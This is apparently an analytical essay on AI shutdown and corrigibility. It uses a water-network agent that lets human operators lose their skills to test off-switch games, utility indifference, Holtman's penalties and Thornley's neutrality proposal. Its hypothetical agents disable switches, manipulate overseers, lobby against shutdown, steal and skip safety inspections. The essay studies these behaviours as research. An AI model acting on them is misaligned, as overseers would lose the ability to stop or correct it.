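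This argument seems less important for dependence. If the human is rational and her decision takes effect automatically, then in the ±10 example deferring does at least as well as acting, whether the action is good or bad. The robot doesn't need to update, and extra weight on the worst case would favour deferring, since −8 is better than −10. The worry is more serious if she makes mistakes or the robot can overrule her.

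Neth complains more broadly that the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If people's signals can mislead, the robot's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these are presumably just as hard to get right. When people depend on the robot, designers also need it to have sensible beliefs about how bad its shutdown would be.

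### When the robot has the wrong values

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if the designers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes the −50 look like +54.

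A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of cases this leads to the −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in the game, so the expected value is negative. Letting the human recommend shutdown doesn't help, because the robot sees no reason to follow the recommendation. Making the robot more uncertain in the ordinary way doesn't help either, because it still wouldn't be uncertain about the thing that is wrong.

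If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe option and shutting down any robot that takes the risky one. This works only if the robot can't find a route that avoids the point where she can give the instruction. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small, simple, verifiable shutdown module that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

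His criticism applies to the shutdown loss, which the robot also has to get right. If the true loss is 8 and the robot takes it to be 0, it will defer readily but see no harm in making people depend on it. If it takes the loss to be 12, it will regard any press of the switch as a mistake, and even a small chance that someone will press it will make the robot prefer to act without asking.

A verified module would deal with the robot's reluctance to stop, but people would still be reluctant to stop it. If the loss really is 12, a rational human won't use the module to prevent an action worth −10.

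### When people know less than the robot

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and also lets the value of being off vary, so a shutdown loss fits into its model unchanged.

One of their examples concerns a robot that has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

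| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better, with an average of 1.75, if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So under the best plan the robot sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational and it wants exactly what she wants.

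More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything useful that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything useful that she knows. Of the assumptions behind deference, the one about what each side knows probably matters most here, because people whose skills have lapsed may move from the first case towards the second. For example, operators who no longer run the water network have less to tell the agent that runs it.

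Limited knowledge also makes people stop using the switch at a smaller shutdown loss. Suppose the robot in the file example always asks, and that refusing causes a shutdown loss. With version 1.0, letting the code run is worth −1 on average, so the human stops refusing once the loss exceeds 1. If she could see which code the robot had written, she would keep refusing the new code until the loss exceeded 5.

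Garber and colleagues show that keeping people better informed can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Better information never lowers the best payoff available to a rational human who understands the robot's policy. So training the operators could be worthwhile even if the agent then consulted them less often.

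Garber and colleagues note that bypassing the human in these examples is, by definition, good for the payoff that she and the robot share. Bypassing her is more worrying if that payoff leaves out something she cares about, which could include what happens after shutdown.

### Asking more than once

These games last one round, and asking carries no penalty. According to Garber and colleagues, earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results depend on feedback having no penalty. In the ±10 example with a rational human, the robot would defer at any penalty below 5 if nobody depended on it, but only at a penalty below 1 if shutdown carried a loss of 8. Waiting for an answer could easily cause a loss of 1 when a pump is failing.

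A larger gap is that the analysis covers only one round, while dependence builds up over time. A robot that defers on each action might still take over people's work step by step, with their approval each time, unless both the robot and the people consider how the next step would change the value of shutdown.

Over a longer period, the robot may learn about people's preferences in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its switch, gather the information and decide for itself. If it could find out for certain whether the action was good, deciding for itself would be worth 1 when the loss is 8, as much as deferring to a rational human and more than deferring to one who makes mistakes.

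## An agent compensated for being shut down

Designers could also offset an agent's incentive to stay on by compensating it for being shut down. They would write its utility function so that, whenever people shut it down, it gets a bonus equal to the utility it loses. The bonus is only a term in that function, so nobody has to give the agent anything.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an example of an AI whose motives people don't fully understand. Someone holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against them. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. But if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would only complicate its plans.

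### How the compensation works

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses this proposal with a simple model in which the agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, *N*, for normal operation and another, *S*, for shutdown.

Simply switching from *N* to *S* when someone presses the button doesn't work. If the agent expects too little from *S*, it will give something up to prevent the press, and if it expects too much, it will try to cause one. A fixed bonus would soon be wrong too, because an agent that was indifferent at first would have a new reason to stay on if it won the lottery.

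The bonus therefore has to vary with what the agent does. If *a* is the agent's first action, its utility is *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if someone does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

E stands for the expected value, given what follows the bar. The first term is what the agent expects from normal operation if it does *a* and nobody presses the button. The second is what it expects from shutdown if it does *a* and someone does. Adding *f*(*a*) to *S* cancels the second amount and puts the first in its place. (Armstrong's original version makes the same adjustment to a single utility function, and compares only worlds with the same history up to the event in question.)

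In the water network, early shutdown corresponds to a press. With the aftermath counted, the compensation works out as follows.

| | Keep | Absorb, aftermath −6 | Absorb, aftermath −600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if nobody presses | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Total after early shutdown, uncompensated | 15 | 4 | −590 |
| Compensation | 3 | 16 | 610 |
| Total after early shutdown, compensated | 18 | 20 | 20 |

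The compensation equals what the agent would otherwise gain by staying on. Once the agent receives it, early and late shutdown are equally good, so it would give up nothing to make either more likely. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent in their model won't accept any loss of normal utility, however small, to change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed.

### Why dependence costs the agent nothing

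The agent now compares a total of 18 under Keep with 20 under Absorb and chooses Absorb, whether the aftermath is −6 or −600. With truncated utility, the compensation would be 9 under Keep and 10 under Absorb, and the totals would again be 18 and 20, so counting the aftermath changes only the size of the compensation.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one action is better by ε if nobody presses the button, and another is better by δ if someone does. The agent prefers the first action, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. In the network, ε is 2 and δ is 11, or 605 with the worse aftermath.

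The minus sign in the formula causes the problem, because anything that makes shutdown worse raises the compensation by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the lesson as "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The city gets no compensation. If the aftermath is −600 and the overseers still shut the agent down early one time in ten, Absorb averages −41 on the uncompensated scale, compared with 16.5 for Keep. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would choose Keep if the chance of early shutdown under Absorb were above about 0.6 per cent. The compensated agent chooses Absorb whatever that chance is, so the overseers can't deter it by staying willing to shut it down or by committing to a draw.

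The compensated agent has a better motive than the maximiser, though. It takes over the operators' work because this yields 2 more units over two periods, not to make the overseers hesitate to shut it down. It would keep the operators in practice if that were even slightly more efficient. By the definition used here, it isn't avoiding shutdown.

The agent also still considers some ways people might have to manage without it. Suppose it breaks down after period 1 with probability *b*, without anyone pressing the button. The harm from a breakdown counts as part of normal operation, so the compensation doesn't cancel it. Keep is then worth 18 − 3*b* and Absorb 20 − 16*b*, so the agent prefers Keep if *b* is above about 15 per cent. An unreliable agent could therefore have a reason to maintain people's skills that a reliable one lacks.

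Designers might try to stop the compensation from rising with dependence, for example by fixing it at 3, the right amount under Keep. The agent would then be indifferent to shutdown if it chose Keep. After Absorb, early shutdown would be worth 7 and late shutdown 20, so dependence would count against Absorb again. But at a 10 per cent chance of early shutdown, the agent would still choose Absorb, which has an expected value of 18.7 compared with 18 for Keep, and it would then lose 13 if it were shut down early. Raising the compensation to cover that loss would remove the agent's reason to avoid shutdown, but it would also remove the deterrent against making people dependent.

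### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Before anyone decides whether to press the button, the compensated agent behaves exactly like an agent that maximises *N* and is certain that nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't accept any inconvenience to do so, even if *S* includes a severe penalty for machines that keep running.

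Like the machinery's stop function, the operators' skills matter mainly after someone presses the shutdown switch. Similar cases include emergency drills, hand-operated valves and the information overseers need to judge whether to use the switch. The agent doesn't want to get rid of any of these, but it would let them lapse to save a minute's work.

Assuming that nobody will press the button also distorts how the agent treats bad news. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the plan at 10. An agent running the water network could make a similar error without building anything. If it expected the overseers to shut it down whenever a serious fault occurred, it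 would have no reason to prevent serious faults.

Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this second problem. They are less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of its stop function, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses by being shut down is central to the method.

The compensation also doesn't make the agent obey once someone has pressed the button. The agent gets *f*(*a*) whatever it does next, so its final choice depends only on *S*. If *S* counts the aftermath and values the second period's work as *N* does, *S* would also have to reward shutting down after Absorb by more than the stake of 16, or 610 if the aftermath were −600. Designers might do better to leave the aftermath out of *S*, because the compensation has already cancelled any deterrent against dependence that counting it would provide.

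### A penalty for letting shutdown go badly

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to repair the design. His simulated agent runs a car factory and scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, each new petrol car scores −2. Without compensation, the agent diverts some of its capacity to lobbying to delay the button press.

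Holtman's compensation, calculated when someone presses the button, is what the agent could still earn from that state under its normal goals minus what it could earn under its shutdown goals. The agent stops lobbying, but it neglects things it will need after the press. In one simulation, it could preserve its ability to build electric cars by giving up a single car, but it doesn't and ends up producing nothing. In another, it invests in a better petrol line just before the press and never uses it.

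He therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 at each step where the agent, if it switched to its shutdown goals, could achieve less than a set minimum on them. The penalty is also included when calculating what the agent would have earned if nobody had pressed the button, so it is the same whether or not anyone does. With this penalty, the factory agent gives up the car.

In the water network example, the penalty could, in theory, deter dependence without bringing back shutdown avoidance. If the shutdown goals count the aftermath and the minimum is 0, the aftermath of 6 under Keep meets the minimum, but the −6 under Absorb doesn't. The value of Absorb therefore drops from 20 to −9,980. The agent chooses Keep, and it still has no reason to prefer an early or late shutdown.

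Whether the agent is deterred depends largely on what the shutdown goals measure. In Holtman's example, the main agent builds a sub-agent, a separate controller that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown goals count finished cars, so they don't penalise an engine line that nobody can stop. Goals that recorded only whether the water agent had switched itself off would also miss lapsed skills.

The test also counts what the agent itself could achieve under its shutdown goals. If those goals allowed it to keep running the pumps, the city could pass the test even if nobody else knew how to run them. To detect dependence, the calculation would have to assume the agent was inactive.

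A minimum gives the agent no reason to keep the aftermath above it, so the agent would let the aftermath fall from 6 to just over 0 for any gain in efficiency. But the penalty for falling below the minimum is so large that a 1 per cent risk would lower the agent's expected utility by 100, more than five times what it can get under Keep. To avoid that risk, the agent might keep operators in endless drills or try to stop them from resigning. Holtman warns that another large penalty in his design, which protects the agent's reward function, could lead the agent to build elaborate defences even against giant meteorites.

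Holtman's treatment of sub-agents helps less with dependence. The compensated factory agent is indifferent to whether a second petrol line has a stop function, and the penalty makes it choose one that does. But a city can still depend on machines that all stop on command. Holtman also imagines a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, where people build engines for its cars. The agent could end the subsidy after the stop button is pressed, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club. He suggests using something like property rights to decide which activities must stop. Operators' skills would then belong to the people, and a rule about what the agent must stop wouldn't protect those skills.

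Holtman also tries paying the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation. The agent then avoids the unstoppable line but lobbies a little. In the network, with an aftermath of −6, the agent would still choose Absorb over Keep, by 19.84 to 17.85. With an aftermath of −600, it would choose Keep, by 17.85 to 13.9. If people already depended on it that heavily, it would have a stake of 61 in staying on.

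Compensation can also be too high. Holtman found that his agent built a device that would sabotage production only if the agent were running on its shutdown goals alone. The device would never operate, but it made shutdown look worse in the calculation. This raised the compensation, so the agent lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman revised the formula to rule this out. An error about dependence could have a similar effect. If designers calculated the compensation separately and valued the aftermath at −600 when the agent expected −6, early shutdown after Absorb would be worth 614 to the agent, and it would try to get itself shut down.

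### Obeying a person the agent has influenced

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt give a counterexample to utility indifference. A person wants the agent to shut down in half of all cases. If the agent doesn't influence her, she asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it. If it manipulates her first, she may not ask even when she wants it. Manipulating her increases the agent's normal reward, so the indifferent agent does it and then obeys whatever instruction she gives. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas it would have been 0 if the agent had simply shut down.

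The compensation has removed any reason to prevent her request, but the agent still has other reasons to influence her, and doing so has the side effect of reducing requests. Absorb works similarly. The compensated agent takes over the operators' work for 2 extra units, which also lowers the chance of early shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent.

The manipulated person, however, is making a mistake by not asking for shutdown, and someone who explained the situation to her might get her to ask. The overseers of the water network may understand their situation perfectly and hesitate because shutdown would do damage. Better information won't change that unless it helps the operators recover their skills. Dependence also reduces the benefit of shutdown even for someone who presses the button at the right moment, whereas a person who saw through manipulation could still get the full benefit.

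Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference keeps people in control under certain conditions. One condition is that shutdown never leaves people worse off than a neutral level, whatever the agent did beforehand. The proof therefore assumes that people never depend on the agent in a way that makes shutdown harmful, whereas their definition of human control requires the agent to avoid such dependence.

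They also consider causal indifference, a variant that gives fixed weights to being asked to shut down and to not being asked. This agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown, because the results of shutdown count towards its score. In their example it still manipulates the person, because manipulation raises its normal reward and it can earn its shutdown reward by obeying afterwards.

Fixed weights can also cause problems. Arbital describes an agent that commits to pressing its button if and only if an approaching asteroid hits the Earth. If the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 per cent, it will act as if this commitment had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. Causal indifference is meant to avoid this by evaluating each instruction as if someone had imposed it from outside, so that the agent gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid.

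## An agent neutral about when it is shut down, scored only until then

Compensation makes a short life exactly as good as a long one, so the amount has to change whenever the value of either life changes. Thornley proposes training agents not to rank short lives against long ones at all. He intends this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want and also fail to make them averse to resisting shutdown. Both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences. For instance, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying them. An agent's running time is much easier to define and observe.

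### Lives the agent doesn't rank

Thornley defines "preference" in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

In his example, you might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although you always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If pistachio and plain mint had exactly equal utility, you would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. Preferences like these are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

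Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent ranks many pairs of lives of the same length but never ranks lives of different lengths. A paperclip maker with POST prefers ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 2, shutdown⟩, but it doesn't rank either against a life one timestep longer, even one in which it makes a million more paperclips. POST goes further than the ice cream example, where enough raisins in the mint would make you choose pistachio every time. Thornley's Second Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with POST, because the theorem covers only agents that can rank any two prospects.

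Incomplete preferences have a known weakness. Someone with these tastes could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something they like less than what they started with. An agent might therefore want to fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it is irrational to base present choices on past ones in this way, but his reply requires only that an agent can do it.

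### Why the agent won't pay for a longer life

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long lives would not therefore resist shutdown about half the time, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses between a life that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. It chooses between lotteries that each give every possible length at least some probability. If an agent gave early shutdown a probability of exactly zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet that ruined it if early shutdown came and paid nothing otherwise.

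He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give nonzero probability to the same set of lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Keep and Absorb are same-length lotteries, although early shutdown has a probability of 0.5 under one and 0.1 under the other. The agent can prefer one such lottery to another, so it doesn't have to choose between Keep and Absorb at random.

Thornley expects that capable agents won't pay to change the odds between outcomes when they have no preference between them, partly because training would discourage it. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick the flavour of your free cone, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent sent to fetch coffee may take either of two identical cups, but if it spends its user's money bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, its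 developers will train it to stop.

An agent with POST has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. More exactly, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y for every length the agent might live and better for at least one, a neutral agent always chooses X.

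In Thornley's paperclip example, an expected-utility maximiser resisted shutdown because resisting was worth 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it was worth 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time. If it shuts down after one timestep, it makes 1 paperclip by allowing shutdown and 0 by resisting. If it shuts down after two, it makes 3 by allowing shutdown and 2 by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though resisting would raise the chance of a second timestep from 10 to 90 per cent.

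This works because resisting shutdown used up a paperclip. Thornley's general condition is that for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length and better for some length. He also assumes that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than another available one. Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply that the agent never resists.

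He thinks the condition on resistance almost always holds, because time, energy and computing power spent resisting can't also go directly towards the agent's goals. He discusses agents that treat their own survival as evidence of their power, and agents that commit in advance to resist or seek shutdown depending on what they learn, but he expects neither to cause much trouble in practice.

### Adding up the lengths

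Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can make its user $1 at once and nothing later, or nothing at once and $3 later if it is still running. The first option earns more if shutdown comes early ($1 against $0), and the second earns more if it comes late ($3 against $1). Neutrality favors an option only if it is at least as good in both cases, so it doesn't settle which to choose.

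Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent has a separate utility function for each length of life, and these functions need a common scale. Developers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. One gives an equal chance of a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing, and the other gives an equal chance of a short life with nothing or a long life with $1. If the agent is indifferent, an extra dollar counts the same in a short life as in a long one. Training the agent to choose randomly between the gambles isn't enough, because it might choose randomly when it can't rank them. Developers also have to train it to consistently choose whichever gamble they slightly improve.

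With a common scale, the agent can trade a gain at one length of life against a loss at another. The investment gives 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to a gamble with equal chances of a short life with 0 and a long life with 2.8. Moving 1.2 units from the long life to the short one changes that gamble's payoffs to 1.2 in the short life and 1.6 in the long one. Because the scale is common, the agent is indifferent to this change. Both payoffs are better than the quick profit's 1 in either life, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the new gamble to the quick profit. If its preferences are transitive, it must also prefer the investment to the quick profit.

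In general, an agent with Neutrality+ adds up an option's utilities across all the possible lengths of its life and chooses the option with the largest sum. The actual probabilities of the lengths don't enter the sum. Developers can still weight the lengths unequally by rescaling the utilities. If they want the agent to treat a short life as half as likely as a long one, they make an extra dollar in a short life count as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one.

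In the water network, the weight on early shutdown works like a probability, so it can be called the as-if probability of early shutdown. Training sets it, and nothing the agent does can change it. The agent needn't hold any false beliefs. It may know that Absorb makes the overseers hesitate, but that knowledge doesn't affect its choice.

### Three kinds of dependence

Now suppose a neutral agent with truncated utility runs the water network. The table compares Keep with three ways of taking over the operators' work, which yield 8, 9 and 10 units a period. All three let the operators' skills lapse and reduce the chance of early shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent.

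| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Expected utility for an ordinary maximiser | Does a neutral agent choose it over Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | 18 | 13.5 | |
| Takeover that lowers output | 8 | 16 | 15.2 | Never |
| Takeover that leaves output unchanged | 9 | 18 | 17.1 | At random |
| Takeover that raises output (Absorb) | 10 | 20 | 19 | Always |

The takeover that lowers output is the clearest success for Thornley's proposal. The takeover's only attraction for an agent is that people become reluctant to shut it down. An ordinary maximiser accepts the lower output for a better chance of a second period. A neutral agent won't make itself indispensable this way, because the takeover leaves it worse off whether it runs for one period or two.

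If the takeover leaves output unchanged, the agent has no preference and chooses at random. Thornley doesn't specify the odds. An agent that tossed a fair coin for each of ten tasks would take over five of them on average, and would leave all ten with people about one time in a thousand.

Exact ties are probably rare, however, and the resources needed to keep people independent will usually break them in favour of dependence. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could spend on its goals. The same is true of the time an agent spends on drills for human operators. So the argument that a neutral agent won't bother to resist shutdown also suggests that it won't bother to keep people able to manage without it.

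Absorb gives more than Keep at either length, so the agent always chooses it, whatever the as-if probability of early shutdown. An aftermath of −600 changes the choice no more than one of −6, because the agent's utility stops at shutdown, before the aftermath. Like the compensated agent, it chooses Absorb only for the extra output, not to avoid shutdown.

The as-if probability matters if dependence takes time to raise output. Suppose that learning the operators' work reduces output to 8 in the first period and raises it to 12 in the second. The total is 8 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late, compared with 9 and 18 for Keep. With Neutrality+, the agent takes over the work if its as-if probability of early shutdown is below two thirds. Developers could set this probability higher to discourage such slow takeovers, but the agent would then neglect other long-term investments too.

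Breakdowns can give this agent, like the compensated one, a reason to keep operators in practice. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so an agent that breaks down hasn't shut down, and what happens still counts until the signal arrives. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth timestep whatever it does. The robot waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing a busy road, because waiting gives it 3 units, while crossing at once gives it an even chance of 4 or 0, an average of 2.

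So if the water agent breaks down after period 1 and the shutdown signal comes only after period 2, its utility includes any damage that unpractised operators do in between. The late-shutdown totals are then the same as for the compensated agent, 18 − 3*b* for Keep and 20 − 16*b* for Absorb, where *b* is the probability of a breakdown. The early-shutdown totals are still 9 and 10. With an as-if probability of one half, the agent prefers Keep if *b* is above about 23 per cent, a risk few cities would accept in an agent running their water. The threshold for the compensated agent was only about 15 per cent, because that agent gave no weight to early shutdown, where Absorb is 1 unit better.

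### Dependence and the factory over the button

Absorb is an exception to the condition that resisting shutdown uses something up. If letting skills lapse counts as resistance, then this resistance benefits the agent, and the agent has no better option that allows shutdown. Thornley's paperclip factory, built on top of the only shutdown button, is an exception for the same reason. The agent already uses all its resources to make paperclips, so it couldn't make more by building the factory elsewhere.

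Thornley calls the factory case accidental resistance because the agent would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. This description also fits the neutral water agent, which would leave the operators' skills alone if Keep were more efficient. It wouldn't hide the problem or obstruct a city that organised its own drills, as long as the drills didn't interfere with its work. If they did, for example by taking pumps offline, it would have a reason to oppose them, but only to protect its output.

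The extra switches he recommends would work against the factory because it is unlikely to block them all. If a badly placed factory has a one in ten chance of blocking any given switch, and the four switches are in unrelated places, the chance of blocking all four is one in ten thousand. But dependence affects every switch at once, so overseers who would hesitate nine times in ten before using one switch would hesitate just as often before using the other three.

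The city would be better off with a fallback for its water supply, such as a second company or a simpler control system on standby. A neutral agent with truncated utility has no reason to provide one, so people would have to arrange and pay for it.

### Recklessness

A neutral agent ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown, even when people would want it to take that effect into account. In Thornley's example, an agent trained to increase its user's bank balance can either work or steal. Working earns $1 now, and the agent will almost certainly still be running at the next timestep, when it can earn another $100. Stealing brings in $2 now, but there is a 99 per cent chance that someone shuts the agent down before it earns the $100. The expected balance is $100 from working and $3 from stealing. The neutral agent steals because stealing leaves the user with more money whether shutdown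 comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

Thornley makes three replies. The first is that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike. The second is that the harm is limited, because the agent then lets people shut it down. The third is that people can then retrain it to care about the law. If retraining reduces the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works instead. He thinks that if developers get only POST right at the first attempt, they could remove the bad effects of recklessness one by one in this way.

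Stealing raises the chance of shutdown and Absorb lowers it, but a neutral agent ignores both effects. The replies about shutdown and retraining are weaker for Absorb, however. An agent that steals gives its overseers a good reason to shut it down and no reason not to. An agent that a city depends on may do nothing that prompts them to shut it down, and by the time they want to, doing so will be harmful.

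Retraining doesn't always require an interruption, though. Developers could copy the agent, retrain the copy and leave the original running the network until the replacement was ready. That seems reasonable if the agent's only fault is letting people's skills lapse, but less so if the overseers suspect the original of something dangerous and want to stop it immediately.

If developers do retrain the agent, Neutrality makes their task easier. They could reduce its utility for each period when the operators are out of practice. A neutral agent would switch to Keep once the deduction exceeded 1 unit a period, the amount Absorb gains in efficiency. An ordinary maximiser with truncated utility would need a deduction of about 2.9 units, because Absorb also gives it a better chance of a second period. Either way, developers would have to notice and measure the lapse while the agent was still running,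 and do the same for every other way in which people might come to depend on it.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. They rewarded simple agents for collecting coins in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. In their main example, a run lasts four timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

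Ordinary training teaches an agent to press the button every time. The researchers instead used a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same maze many times without being able to remember its earlier runs, and earns less for a length that it has already chosen often. On run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

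Here *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set at 0.9. Suppose the agent has made two long runs and no short ones. On its third run, it can earn at most 0.9 by making a long run and about 1.11 by making a short one. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember which length is due, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

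The researchers measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of an agent's choice between run lengths. When there are two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of the coin value available in a run of the chosen length that the agent collects. After 131,072 runs, DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. The two groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed.

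Dividing by *m* makes the best short and long runs equally rewarding, but nobody will know the right divisor for an agent deployed in the real world. So Thornley and colleagues removed the divisor and varied how much more one length offered than the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that an agent with such a strong tendency would still have no good reason to give anything up to change the odds of each length.

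In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method works with neural networks and in mazes the agent hasn't seen. They trained agents on 976 mazes with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 mazes built from new designs.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts described two coins and a button that gave the model more time, and it had to choose one of five courses of action. The coins in the 1,000 test prompts had higher values than those in training.

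| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C agents | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The ordinary language model pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 test cases. The DReST model did this in 436 cases, and in the other 564 it left the button alone and took the smaller coin. It never chose any of the three wasteful options.

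The maze agents trained with DReST did worse than the ordinary agents on the training mazes but better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from overfitting to details of the training mazes that don't carry over. The language model took much longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward, so the method may require more training in some settings.

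### What neutrality costs in performance

Thorstad objects that these agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they give up a lot of performance for safety. In his example maze, there are two coins, a run lasts two timesteps, and pressing a button adds three more. The ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The neutral agent often takes only what it can get in two timesteps. Adding more coins beyond the button can make this loss arbitrarily large, and the neutral agent still chooses the short run just as often.

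Both agents can score perfectly on usefulness because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. For the same reason, the higher scores that Cullen and colleagues found for maze agents trained with DReST don't resolve the objection. The researchers acknowledge that total coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent trained to maximise that total would learn to prefer longer runs, which they are trying to prevent.

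Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept their money. This person overlooks that paying taxes helps keep them out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that a neutral agent isn't making this mistake. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but an agent with POST has no corresponding preference for a longer life. Thornley's reply defends the agent's reasoning but doesn't show that the agent will perform well, because the people it works for may well want it to keep running.

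Suppose the water agent is already running the network under Absorb and has to give up 1 unit of output in the first period for a safety inspection. If it skips the inspection, the chance that the overseers shut it down early rises from one in ten to nine in ten. Its average score is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 if it attends and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 if it skips. The neutral agent still skips, because skipping scores higher both if it is shut down early (10 rather than 9) and if it is not (20 rather than 19). Its developers would have to give it some other reason to attend.

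Some of the tax, however, comes from the agent doing what the proposal is meant to make it do. When the neutral agent refused the takeover that lowered output, its expected output was 13.5 instead of 15.2, a loss of 1.7. But the takeover has the higher expected output only because people would be afraid to switch the agent off, and the figures leave out the harm to the city if they did. A fair estimate of the tax would have to separate cases where the agent runs longer because people want it to from cases where they feel unable to shut it down.

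Thorstad's maze also shows the tax in a form that should be less common outside the laboratory. The agent in the maze knows exactly how long it will run if it presses the button, so it chooses between lengths at random. If Thornley is right that capable agents are always somewhat uncertain how long they will run, they will choose consistently by Neutrality+, and the losses will come from cases like the inspection and the theft.

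### What happens after the last coin

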